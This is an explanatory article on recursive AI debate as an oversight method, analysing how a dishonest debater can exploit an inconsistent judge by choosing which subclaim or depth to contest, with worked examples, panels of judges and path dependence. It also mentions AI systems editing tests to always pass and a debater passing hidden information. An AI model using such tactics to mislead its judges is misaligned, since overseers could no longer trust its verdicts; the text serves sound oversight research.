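# Inconsistent judges in AI debate: can a debater win by choosing which subclaim to contest?

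## How recursive debate reaches a verdict

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judge decides which argued better, and the winner earns a reward in training. In the recursive form, the debaters split a disputed claim into smaller claims, pick one to argue about, and repeat the process until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to rule on. The judge's ruling on that claim settles the whole dispute.

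### The purpose of debate

Training an AI system requires a signal that separates good outputs from bad ones. For easy tasks, a person can supply this signal by doing the task, such as labelling an image. People cannot perform some other tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. Irving and colleagues were concerned with harder tasks, where a person can neither produce the answer nor tell whether a proposed answer is right. A second AI system could help by pointing out flaws, but the person may also struggle to assess an alleged flaw, and the objection to it may have flaws of its own. In debate, this exchange continues until a person knows enough to decide.

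*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in late 2019, compares the problem to hiring an expert. If a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has an incentive to be lazy and give answers that sound plausible. An AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics would have the same incentive if its reward came from unaided human ratings. The team wanted a payment scheme that would let a non-expert reliably get correct answers from experts. They tested schemes on short, tricky physics questions, with people standing in for the AI debaters, and aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

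The same worry now applies to the ordinary work of AI agents. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider an agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent must make many small decisions with several defensible options and meet unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished paper as a whole. Mistakes in supervision can also be harmful. In slightly misconfigured training environments for software engineering, AI systems have learned to edit the tests so that they always pass. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect supervision to get harder as AI systems match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks.

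### From a claim to a ruling

In the original game, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. After training, the system can answer directly, without a debate. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present this as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

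The first illustration is a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob answers with Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They don't discuss the beaches, the February temperatures or the merits of Hawaii. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. All the possible points and counterpoints can be pictured as the branches of a tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. The correct answer depends on the entire tree, which is too large to show anyone. The hope is that one path, chosen by two strong opponents, is good evidence about the rest, much as an amateur at Go can learn which of two professionals is better by watching them play and seeing the score.

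Recursive debate makes the tree of claims explicit. The claim at the top rests on a few *subclaims*, which together are meant to support it, and each subclaim can rest on further subclaims. A *leaf* is a subclaim that isn't split further, so the judge rules on it directly. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, too many for any judge to count. She must also say how many fall in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the figure for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. Each round halves the range, so a range of 2ⁿ numbers is down to one number after *n* rounds, and the judge only has to check some addition and test that number for primality.

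Barnes and colleagues turned this idea into rules that people could follow. In their earlier free-form debates, the dishonest debater would ignore awkward questions, pretend to misunderstand them, or steer the conversation back to the most appealing part of the case. Under the new rules, each debater supports a position with two to four short claims, then raises objections to the other's argument. The other debater either concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, which follows the same steps. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches a preset depth, the judge reads the transcript and picks the winner of the final round, who wins the whole debate. The judge uses the earlier rounds mainly for context.

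The worked example is a small version of the prime-counting debate. One debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the other says there are eight. The dispute narrows to the primes up to 10, where they claim five and four, and then to the numbers between 5 and 10, where they claim two and one. The judge can count the primes in this last interval without having to count those between 10 and 20. The honest debater has already made the opponent agree that the interval excludes 5, so its only prime is 7.

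The split of a claim into subclaims has to be sound. If the subclaims could all be true while the main claim was false, the judge would learn little from a ruling on a subclaim, so Barnes and colleagues allow objections to the structure of an argument as well as to its parts. Li and colleagues handle the same requirement by having everyone agree at the outset on a rule for determining the truth of the claim from the truth of its subclaims. Under their simplest rule, the claim is true when all of its subclaims are true.

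The other feature is that the reward depends on the ruling at the end of the path. In the basic version, the reward is a win or a loss. Irving and colleagues also consider a graded version, in which the judge gives Alice a score between −1 and 1 and Bob receives the negative of it. They suggest this because a debater who expects to lose a win-or-lose game may have reason to gamble on a misleading argument. Because human time is expensive, they also propose training a model to predict human rulings and having it judge most debates.

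### Who chooses the branch

At each split, someone has to choose which subclaim the debate continues on. The designs differ in who makes this *branch choice*.

In the prime-counting debate, the claim's opponent chooses which subclaim to contest. This makes sense when a claim needs all of its parts to be true, because one false part is enough to refute it and the opponent has every reason to look for that part. If the claim's author could choose freely, a liar whose argument had one true part and one false part would steer the debate to the true one. A design that lets the author choose therefore needs some other constraint. In prover-estimator debate, the protocol of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the opponent assigns probabilities to the subclaims before the author picks one to dispute.

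In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob can either object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or select a subclaim. If he selects a subclaim, the strategy they prescribe is to draw it at random with suitable probabilities. In their example, a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. A random draw from her two thirds finds one of these at least a quarter of the time, since a sixth is a quarter of two thirds. Bob does not need to know where the lie is, and repeating the debate makes it very likely that he finds it. If a false claim has just two parts, both of which must be true for the claim to hold, choosing between them with a fair coin finds a false part at least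 half the time.

Barnes and colleagues left open in their 2019 rules how to choose which of the challenged objections to pursue. To be conservative, they let the dishonest debater choose. This does the honest debater little harm as long as the judge rules correctly, because an honest debater who understands the subject raises only sound objections and challenges only unsound ones, and so is on the right side of every dispute the opponent could pick. Letting the opponent choose looks riskier for the honest debater if the judge is reliable on some of those disputes and unreliable on others.

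A later version of the rules had both debaters propose a branch and picked between the proposals at random. This let a dishonest debater return to the same question whenever its proposal was picked, which could keep the debate from reaching a leaf. To prevent this, the rules were changed so that a debater who wants to continue must give up a small part of its score. If only one debater is willing to do so, that debater chooses the branch. If both are willing, one of them is selected at random to choose, and if neither is, the debate stops.

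### The judge's credences

The prime-counting judge can be certain at the end because arithmetic settles whether 7 is prime, but most disputes leave some doubt. Irving and colleagues observed that several weak pieces of evidence may combine into a strong case. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. They added that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. In their theoretical model, they set this difficulty aside and assume that the judge is limited in what it can work out but makes no errors.

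To describe a judge who is unsure, one needs the notion of a *credence*, the probability that the judge assigns to a statement. A credence of 1 is certainty that the statement is true, 0 is certainty that it is false, and 0.5 is an even split. Writing P(A) for the credence in a statement A, two rules of probability are enough for now:

- **Negation.** P(not A) = 1 − P(A). A judge who gives 0.7 to "the test passed" should give 0.3 to "the test did not pass".
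- **Conjunction.** P(A and B) is never greater than P(A), and never greater than P(B). Every situation in which A and B are both true is also a situation in which A is true, so the pair cannot be more probable than either of its members.

The example used from here on concerns a software update. Let X be the claim "this code change is safe to deploy". It has two subclaims:

- Y1: "it behaves as specified".
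- Y2: "it breaks no other service".

Alice, Bob and the judge all agree that X holds exactly when Y1 and Y2 both hold. P(X) should therefore equal P(Y1 and Y2), and by the conjunction rule it should be no higher than either P(Y1) or P(Y2). The debate also needs a *verdict rule*, which turns the judge's credence in the contested statement into a result. Here the judge accepts the statement if that credence is above 0.5 and rejects it otherwise. Alice, who defends the change, wins if the judge accepts the statement; otherwise Bob wins.

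Suppose the change does what its specification asks but also renames a data field that the company's billing service reads. Y2 is then false, so X is false. Alice claims X anyway and offers Y1 and Y2 in support. Bob has the branch choice. He accepts Y1, so he contests Y2 and shows the judge the line of billing code that uses the old name. Alice replies that the billing service might have a fallback. In a longer debate, Y2 could split again, with one subclaim for each service that depends on the code, but here the judge can rule on Y2 directly, so it is a leaf.

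Having heard both sides, this judge could spread their probability over the four possible situations as follows.

| Situation | Is X true? | Judge's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as specified, breaks nothing else | Yes | 0.18 |
| Behaves as specified, breaks another service | No | 0.72 |
| Does not behave as specified, breaks nothing else | No | 0.02 |
| Does not behave as specified, breaks another service | No | 0.08 |

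The four probabilities add up to 1, and the judge's credence in each claim is the sum of the rows where that claim is true. P(Y1) is 0.18 + 0.72 = 0.90, P(Y2) is 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20, and P(X) is 0.18. The judge rejects the contested subclaim, Y2, because its probability is 0.20. Bob therefore wins, and Alice's training pushes her away from defending changes of this kind. The judge would have reached the same verdict if asked about X directly, because P(X) is 0.18.

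Suppose instead that the change is safe and Bob objects dishonestly. After the arguments, the judge's credences are 0.90 in Y1, 0.78 in Y2 and 0.72 in X. Bob loses whichever subclaim he contests, and a direct ruling on X would again give the same verdict.

In each of these debates the judge has to give only one credence, for Y2 or whichever subclaim Bob contests. The example supplies the other two, but the procedure neither requires them nor compares them. The three credences are consistent here because they come from the same table. A human judge without a table might consider the deployment as a whole on one occasion, the specification on another and the neighbouring services on a third, and form a separate opinion each time. What happens to the verdict if the judge's credences in X, Y1 and Y2 are inconsistent?

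## What makes a judge incoherent, and what does not

Judges who make mistakes, waver or disagree with one another can all look inconsistent, so the word needs an exact meaning. In the deployment example, a judge's credences in X, Y1 and Y2 are consistent if a single table of probabilities for the four possible situations could have produced all three, even if the judge has no such table in mind.

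The same test works for any set of statements. It considers every combination of true and false that the agreed links between the statements allow. A probability distribution gives each of these combinations a number no lower than 0, and the numbers add up to 1. A judge's credences are *coherent* if there is a distribution under which the credence in each statement equals the total probability of the combinations in which that statement is true. If no distribution does this, the judge is *incoherent*. From here on, c(X) is the credence a judge actually gives to X, which may not obey the rules that govern P(X).

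The mathematician Bruno de Finetti introduced coherence in 1931 and defined it through bets. Credences are coherent if no combination of bets at the odds they imply is guaranteed to lose money. His theorem, which appears as an equivalence in *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events*, shows that this definition agrees with the one above, because credences pass the betting test exactly when some probability distribution extends them. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, points out that coherence generalises ordinary logical consistency. If a judge gives every statement in a set a credence of 1, coherence means that the statements could all be true together.

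### The bounds for a claim with two parts

X holds exactly when Y1 and Y2 both hold. Write a for c(Y1) and b for c(Y2). Once a judge has given all three credences, only one table could match them:

| Situation | Probability it must have |
|---|---|
| Y1 and Y2 both true | c(X) |
| Only Y1 true | a − c(X) |
| Only Y2 true | b − c(X) |
| Neither true | 1 − a − b + c(X) |

None of these entries may be negative. The two middle rows therefore require c(X) to be no higher than a and no higher than b. The top and bottom rows require it to be at least 0 and at least a + b − 1. Putting these together gives

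max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ c(X) ≤ min(a, b).

The four entries always add up to 1, so any value of c(X) within this range gives a proper table. The judge is coherent if c(X) lies within the range and incoherent otherwise.

Marginal Revolution's *The Frechet Probability Bounds* (2015) explains the same inequality and notes that it holds whether the two events are correlated or independent. The upper bound is the conjunction rule from earlier. An example shows why the lower bound holds. If a judge gives 0.8 to each subclaim, Y1 and Y2 each have a 0.2 probability of being false. Even if they are never false together, the probability that one of them is false is only 0.4, so the probability that both are true is at least 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the version for any number of subclaims. If the uncertainty of a statement is 1 minus its probability,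 the uncertainty of a conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises that imply it.

Coherence usually allows a judge a range of credences. The judge who thought the change safe gave 0.90 to Y1 and 0.78 to Y2, so any credence in X from 0.68 to 0.78 would have been coherent. If the two subclaims were independent, the credence in X should be 0.90 × 0.78, or about 0.70. The judge gave 0.72, which makes sense for someone who thinks that engineers who follow a specification carefully also tend to avoid breaking other services. Mundici proves the general result, which is also de Finetti's, that credences in some statements limit the credence in any further statement to an interval. The interval is empty if the original credences were incoherent, and it can also be a single point. For example, if Y1 and Y2 cannot both be false, the bottom row of the table must be 0 and c(X)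 must be a + b − 1.

### Judges P and Q

Two judges' credences can break the bounds in opposite directions. Judge P gives 0.8 to Y1, 0.8 to Y2 and only 0.3 to X. Perhaps the company has just had two bad deployments, and P is pessimistic about deployment in general but finds nothing wrong with the test report or the list of dependent services. Judge Q gives 0.9 to Y1, 0.4 to Y2 and 0.7 to X. Q may trust the engineer who wrote the change and like it as a whole, but grow wary when thinking about the neighbouring services.

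| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| c(Y1), c(Y2) | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.4 |
| Coherent range for c(X) | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Actual c(X) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Required probability: both true | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Required probability: only Y1 true | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Required probability: only Y2 true | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Required probability: neither true | −0.3 | 0.4 |

Each judge would need a situation with a probability of −0.3, which is impossible.

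Judge Q's mistake is visible from two credences, because c(X) is higher than c(Y2). Judge P's mistake is harder to spot, because any two of P's credences are compatible and only all three together conflict.

Incoherence alone doesn't show which credence is wrong, because each judge could fix it in several ways. P could raise c(X) to 0.6, lower c(Y1) to 0.5, or change all three credences by 0.1, lowering c(Y1) and c(Y2) to 0.7 and raising c(X) to 0.4. Q could raise c(Y2), lower c(X), or move both to 0.55. Choosing between these fixes requires evidence about the code.

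Under the earlier verdict rule, with its cut-off of 0.5, Judge P accepts Y1 and Y2 but rejects X. Judge Q accepts X and Y1 but rejects Y2. In both cases, the result of a debate about X can depend on which statement the judge rules on, and a debater who knows this can try to steer the debate toward the statement whose ruling helps them.

### Error and noise

A coherent judge can be badly wrong. Suppose a judge misses the problem with the change that renames a field the billing service reads, and gives 0.95 to Y1, 0.90 to Y2 and 0.87 to X. These numbers are coherent, because X falls within the allowed range of 0.85 to 0.90. But Y2 and X are false, and the judge accepts both. Bob loses whichever of the three claims the judge rules on, so he needed a better argument about the billing code, and choosing a different branch would not have helped him.

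Even complete certainty in a falsehood can be coherent. Assignments of true and false in ordinary logic are probability functions that use only 1 and 0, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A judge who is certain of X, Y1 and Y2 therefore passes the test even if the change breaks services. Judge Q fails the test but does better than this judge on the question that matters here, because Q rejects Y2.

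Random noise is a different fault. People asked the same question twice may give different answers, depending on what they noticed or how tired they were. Suppose a judge's settled credences are 0.80 in Y1, 0.80 in Y2 and 0.62 in X, which is just above the lower bound of 0.60. Each answer the judge gives may be up to 0.05 too high or too low. If the judge answers 0.84, 0.83 and 0.58, the lower bound for X becomes 0.67. The answer of 0.58 is below that, so the answers are incoherent.

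If the noisy judge's errors are as likely to be high as low, asking many times and averaging the answers will recover its settled, coherent credences. Judge P's averages would still be 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. A single set of answers can't distinguish the two judges, because random errors can make the noisy judge's answers look like P's. The difference matters because an opponent can learn that a particular judge reliably underrates whole deployments, but can't predict the direction of a random error.

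### Obfuscated arguments

Sometimes a debate fails because neither debater can find the false subclaim. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how often this happened when they tested debate with people. A dishonest debater could build an argument that both sides knew was flawed, with the flaw hidden so well that neither could point to it.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a very large number used in cryptography. The honest debater runs a quick test that proves the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and splits this into the subclaims that there are none below some middling value and none above it. One of these subclaims has to be false. To know which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor such numbers. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range without making the task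 any easier. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* also uses primality as its example, and defines the problem as one where finding the wrong answer is computationally intractable for both debaters.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, since the honest debater could explain to the judge that searching for factors is much harder than testing for primality. Their physics debates worried them more, because for every question they had been studying, it seemed possible to construct a dishonest argument that they could not distinguish from an honest one. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost any step the judge checks in the dishonest one.

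They also give a version in pure logic, which shows how little this has to do with incoherence. To defend a false statement F, a debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both A and "if A then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Splitting both in a similar way produces four leaves, exactly one of which is false.

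A judge who knows all this should give 0.75 to each leaf and 0 to F. These credences are only just coherent, because the four leaves' uncertainties of 0.25 add up to exactly F's uncertainty of 1. After ten rounds of splitting, the judge could coherently give each of the 1,024 leaves a credence above 0.999 while remaining certain that F is false. The problem comes from the limits on what the debaters can compute, so a more consistent judge would not remove it.

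Barnes and Christiano changed how debaters state probabilities for claims that conflict. If A and B are each 50% likely but can't both be true, a debater who gives only those two figures leaves out the conflict. Under the revised rules, the debater says that A is 50% likely and that B has no chance of being true if A is. The judge then learns that A and B can't both be true, but not which one is false.

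### The effect of a cut-off

The verdict rule can produce conflicting verdicts even if the judge's credences are coherent. Suppose that ten other services depend on the code, and Alice splits Y2, "it breaks no other service", into ten subclaims, one for each service. The judge gives each subclaim a credence of 0.9 and treats them as independent. With a cut-off of 0.5, the judge accepts all ten. But the probability that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the judge rejects Y2.

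A similar case is Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. In a large, fair lottery with one winner, it is reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose, but not that every ticket will lose, because the small doubts about each ticket add up.

A stricter cut-off makes the conflict rarer but does not eliminate it. At a cut-off of 0.95, two independent subclaims that each have a probability of 0.96 both pass, but their conjunction has a probability of about 0.92 and fails. Only a cut-off of 1 would rule this out.

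With two subclaims, the effect can produce the same verdicts as Judge P's. A judge who gives 0.7 to Y1, 0.7 to Y2 and 0.45 to X is coherent, since 0.45 is above the lower bound of 0.4, but still accepts both subclaims and rejects the whole. An observer who sees only the verdicts has to ask for the credences to tell this judge from P.

Whatever produces them, these three verdicts can't all be right. Suppose that a judge accepts Y1, accepts Y2 and rejects X.

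- If Y1 and Y2 are both true, then X is true, so the judge was wrong to reject X.
- If Y1 or Y2 is false, the judge was wrong to accept it.

One of these cases must hold, so at least one of the three verdicts is wrong whatever the truth about the code. When both subclaims are false, two verdicts are wrong. Judge Q, who accepts X and rejects Y2, must also have at least one verdict wrong. If Y2 is true, Q was wrong to reject it, and if Y2 is false, X is also false and Q was wrong to accept it.

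A judge who would accept both subclaims but reject X would give Alice the win in a debate that ends at Y2 and Bob the win in a debate about X itself. One of those results must be wrong, although the judge gives only one verdict in a recursive debate, and that verdict may be correct. This is true of a coherent judge with a cut-off as well as of Judge P, so coherence alone does not guarantee that every path leads to the same result.

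### Panels of judges

Using several judges is an obvious way to guard against one person's lapses, but a panel can contradict itself even if none of its members does. Suppose three judges vote on the deployment:

| | Y1 | Y2 | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Second judge | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Third judge | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Majority | Accept | Accept | Reject |

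Every row except the last is logically consistent. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts, where three judges may have to decide a case that depends on two conditions, and named it the doctrinal paradox. The more general name is the *discursive dilemma*.

List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No voting rule can guarantee that a panel's verdicts are consistent with one another if the rule decides each statement from the votes on that statement alone, gives every member equal weight, and has to work for any combination of individually consistent opinions.

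Averaging the members' credences avoids this result, because an average can take any value between 0 and 1. If each member is coherent, each member's credences match a table of probabilities. Averaging those tables row by row gives another table of probabilities, which matches the averaged credences. In Mundici's geometric treatment, probability distributions form a convex set, meaning an average of points in the set is also in the set.

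Suppose the first judge gives 0.9 to Y1, 0.9 to Y2 and 0.85 to X. The second gives 0.9, 0.2 and 0.15, and the third gives 0.2, 0.9 and 0.15. Their averages are about 0.67, 0.67 and 0.38. The average for X is above its lower bound of 0.33, so the panel is still coherent. But if the panel applies a cut-off of 0.5 to these averages, it accepts Y1 and Y2 but rejects X, just as the majority did.

Majority voting is a case of the same thing. Two thirds of the panel favoured Y1, two thirds favoured Y2 and one third favoured X, and these shares are coherent if read as credences. A majority vote applies a cut-off of one half to them, so the panel's verdicts are that Y1 and Y2 are true and X is false. Those verdicts are incoherent, since nobody can coherently be certain of all three. Whether the panel counts as an incoherent judge therefore depends on whether it reports its vote shares or its verdicts.

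Averaging is also guaranteed to give coherent credences only if every member rates every statement. Suppose the work is divided so that the second judge rates Y1 and X and the third rates Y2. The combined credences are 0.9 for Y1, 0.9 for Y2 and 0.15 for X, but the first two require a credence of at least 0.8 for X. The combined judge is therefore incoherent, even though both people are coherent. A training process that sends each leaf to whoever is free could easily produce such a judge.

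### When the order of questions changes the outcome

A panel that notices a clash can resolve it by sticking to what it has already decided. The political theorist Christian List studied this policy in a 2002 working version of *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*. In the model, an agent (a person or a group) considers statements one at a time. If earlier decisions settle the new statement, the agent follows them, even against its inclination. Otherwise it follows its inclination.

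With the three judges above, the policy produces opposite results depending on which claims the panel decides first. If the panel starts with Y1 and Y2, it accepts both by majority and then has to accept X, although two of its three members think X is false. If it starts with X, it rejects X, accepts Y1, and then has to reject Y2. No member changes their mind, and both sequences end in consistent decisions. The company deploys the change after the first sequence and holds it back after the second.

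In one of List's examples, a single person finds several claims about compulsory national service plausible. Young people should be free to choose what to do after school, and if so, compulsory service isn't justifiable. But compulsory service reduces youth crime, and if so, it is justifiable. Someone who starts with freedom concludes that compulsory service is unjustifiable, and someone who starts with crime concludes the opposite. Both reason validly from claims they were inclined to accept.

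List (2004) reports that certain failures of rationality are necessary and sufficient for this kind of *path dependence*. According to the working version of the article, two orders can lead to opposite decisions on a statement only if the agent's initial inclinations contradict each other, with some implying the statement and others implying its negation. If the inclinations are consistent but the agent fails to accept something that follows from them, one order may lead the agent to accept the statement and another to leave it open, but no order leads the agent to declare it false.

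The ten services fit this weaker description if the judge may leave questions open. List shows that a panel deciding on two subclaims and their conjunction avoids outright contradiction if it requires a majority of more than two thirds. The conjunction bound gives the same threshold for one judge's credences. Suppose the judge accepts only statements with credence above 2/3 and declares false only those with credence below 1/3. If it accepts Y1 and Y2 and its credences are coherent, then c(X) is above 1/3, so it can't declare X false. For a claim with ten subclaims, the threshold has to rise to 10/11. The drawback is that such strict thresholds can leave many questions undecided. The panel of three above, for example, would reach no verdict on Y1, Y2 or X.

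List concludes that in politics, whoever sets the agenda may be able to determine the outcome. Group members can also gain by voting insincerely on an early question to change what the group must decide later. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List apply the model to framing effects, in which a person's choice changes with how someone presents the problem. They treat the choice as a decision on one target statement, with other statements in the background.

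Choosing a branch in a recursive debate resembles agenda-setting, with two differences. List's agents accept or reject statements outright rather than assigning them credences, though he notes that the model could be extended to include them. The agents also remember their earlier decisions and keep later ones consistent with them, whereas a debate judge who rules on a single leaf has no earlier ruling to respect.

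## How choosing the subclaim changes who wins

Because a debate judge may rule on only one leaf, a conflict between the judge's credences can go unnoticed. A debater who knows about it can use it, and the attack runs as follows:

1. The judge's credences in a claim and its subclaims conflict.
2. The debate puts only part of the argument to the judge.
3. A debater influences which part.
4. That debater can predict how the judge would rule on each part.
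5. The debater can therefore win by choosing which statement the judge rules on, and the verdict can depend on that choice instead of on the truth.

### How far the premises hold

Some conflicts are harmless under a win-or-lose rule. A judge who gives 0.9 to Y1, 0.9 to Y2 and 0.75 to X is incoherent, because X should get at least 0.8. But this judge accepts all three statements, so the choice of which one to contest doesn't affect who wins. The attack works only if the judge's credences are on opposite sides of the cut-off, as they are for Judges P and Q.

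Debate is designed to examine only part of an argument, because human attention is scarce. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a dispute over a large code change that narrows to one function, then to one library call, then to which version of the library the company runs. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the change. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how little checking can suffice in theory. Alice writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that gate. For a circuit of a million gates, the verifier reads about 23 bits. The verifier applies a fixed rule, so Bob cannot win by pointing to a correct gate. But a human judge may doubt a correct step, in which case a debater can win by contesting it.

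Under most rules, even a debater who doesn't choose the branch influences what the judge sees, by deciding how to split a claim and which objections to concede. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a milder use of this freedom. Their debater reports probabilities accurately enough to win, but picks among the acceptable reports to pass on information about an unrelated matter. The verdict stays correct in that case, but selection can change it when the judge is inconsistent.

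The premise that most needs evidence is that debaters can predict how the judge will rule. Training gives them a reason to learn this in the project that the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes, because their reward comes from the judge's stated confidence. A debater whose side gets 75% earns a small positive reward, and the opponent earns a small negative one. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models arguing subjective questions tended to prefer the position that suited the judge's assigned persona over the one they had favoured beforehand.

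In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, an honest program and a lying one both saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing its pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. Neither could fake a pixel, but both could test their moves on the classifier in advance. With six pixels revealed, the honest program won on 88.9% of images if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but on only 74.4% if any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the liar. Both figures beat the classifier's 59.4% accuracy on six random pixels, so letting both sides choose helped the correct answer overall. The successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, for example passing a 5 off as an 8. Although pixels aren't subclaims, the liar chose among true pixels by how one particular judge would react to them, which is the skill a debater needs to win by choosing which subclaim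 to contest.

Nobody can run thousands of trial moves on a person, so Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues used language models as stand-ins in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They wrote debates about detective puzzles and reworked one side's speeches with jargon, padding, fallacies or anchoring (giving early information undue weight). They kept a reworked debate only if at least one of six models' rulings shifted toward that side and none shifted away. Among 369 human judges, the reworking shifted rulings toward the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The study varied how debaters argued, not which subclaim they contested, so it supports the prediction premise only indirectly.

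Bob can benefit from predicting the judge even if his predictions are imperfect. If he can tell seven times out of ten which of two subclaims the judge doubts, he wins seven debates out of ten instead of the five he would win by choosing at random.

### Judge Q and the choice of branch

Suppose that after both sides have argued, judge Q gives credence 0.9 to Y1 ("it behaves as specified"), 0.4 to Y2 ("it breaks no other service") and 0.7 to X ("this code change is safe to deploy"), so the arguments have not removed the inconsistency. Alice defends X and Bob attacks it. The honest debater is the one whose position on X is true.

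| What is true | Honest debater | Q rules on Y1 | Q rules on Y2 | Q rules on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y1 and Y2, so X | Alice | Alice wins | Bob wins (wrong) | Alice wins |
| Only Y1 | Bob | Alice wins (wrong) | Bob wins | Alice wins (wrong) |
| Only Y2 | Bob | Alice wins (wrong) | Bob wins | Alice wins (wrong) |
| Neither | Bob | Alice wins (wrong) | Bob wins | Alice wins (wrong) |

If Bob chooses the branch, he contests Y2 and wins in every row. If Alice could choose, she would send the debate to Y1 and win in every row. The facts about the code determine whether the verdict is correct, but they don't affect who wins.

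When X is true, the dishonest Bob defeats a claim that Q believes, because in recursive debate one flaw is enough to refute an argument. Irving and colleagues contrast this with competitive debating, where a team loses credit for leaving any of its opponent's arguments unanswered. They thought judges might find the one-flaw rule unintuitive and be tempted to keep believing a persuasive point after the debater who made it had lost on a weaker one. Q may well still think the change is safe after ruling for Bob.

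When the change breaks the billing service, Bob is right to make the same move. Q was wrong to be confident in the claim as a whole, and contesting Y2 directs Q to the real fault, which is how recursive debate is supposed to work. An observer who sees only that Bob contested Y2 and won can't tell this debate from the one in which he cheated.

In an example of the third row, the change breaks no other service but calculates a discount contrary to its specification. Bob is honest about X and knows where the fault is. If he contests Y1, the false subclaim, he loses, because Q gives it 0.9. He wins only by contesting Y2, which is true. The company then rightly holds the change back, but for a false reason. Engineers who act on the debate will search the neighbouring services and leave the discount error unfixed.

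### Judge P and the choice of depth

Judge P gives 0.8 to each subclaim and 0.3 to X. Bob loses whether he contests Y1 or Y2, so choosing between them doesn't help him. The winner depends on whether the debate moves to a subclaim, where Alice wins, or stops at X, where Bob wins.

Suppose Alice defends a claim X about deployment, Bob disputes it, and the judge is wrong about X as a whole but right about each of its subclaims. If X is true, Alice is the honest debater, and the debate should move to the subclaims, which the judge assesses correctly. Bob, who is dishonest in this case, will try to keep the judge's attention on X as a whole.

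If X is false because the change breaks the billing service, Bob is honest and needs the debate to stop. Alice, now dishonest, gains by offering subclaims. According to Barnes and colleagues, a key requirement is that the honest debater can focus on the flawed part of an argument and that the outcome then depends on that part. Bob can meet both conditions by contesting Y2, but he still loses because P accepts Y2.

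The stopping rule therefore matters as much as the branch choice. In the original proposal, the debate ends when one side resigns because it doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence doesn't end it, since the traveller deciding on a holiday might have settled on Bali before hearing about the passport. The side that is behind therefore controls how deep the debate goes. If P currently rejects X, Alice is behind and has good reason to move the debate to a part of X.

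Under the 2019 rules of Barnes and colleagues, either debater can stop the debate alone by raising no objections and conceding all of the opponent's. Stopping has a disadvantage, because any objection a debater concedes becomes part of that debater's own argument. The organisers also tell the judge to assume that no obvious objection to the remaining claims would have succeeded. If Bob leaves Y1 and Y2 alone so that P will rule on X, this instruction may raise P's credence in X above 0.5. Under the later version of the rules, either debater can instead continue the debate alone by giving up a little of its score, so Alice can take the debate down to the subclaims whatever Bob prefers.

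The winner can change more than once as the debate goes deeper. Suppose Y2 splits into "it breaks no internal service" and "it breaks no customer-facing service", and P gives these 0.9 and 0.4. Bob wins if the debate stops at X, Alice wins if it stops at Y2, and Bob wins again if it reaches the claim about customer-facing services. Irving and colleagues say that debate isn't working if each new statement still swings the judge at the end, and they suggest measuring this by asking for the judge's opinion along the way. With a judge like P, the answers could mislead, because P might report a steady 0.3 for X throughout and still give Alice the win on Y2.

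### What coherence protects

A coherent judge rules out some of these results. Suppose X holds exactly when all of Y1, …, Yn hold. Coherence then requires

c(X) ≤ min c(Yi).

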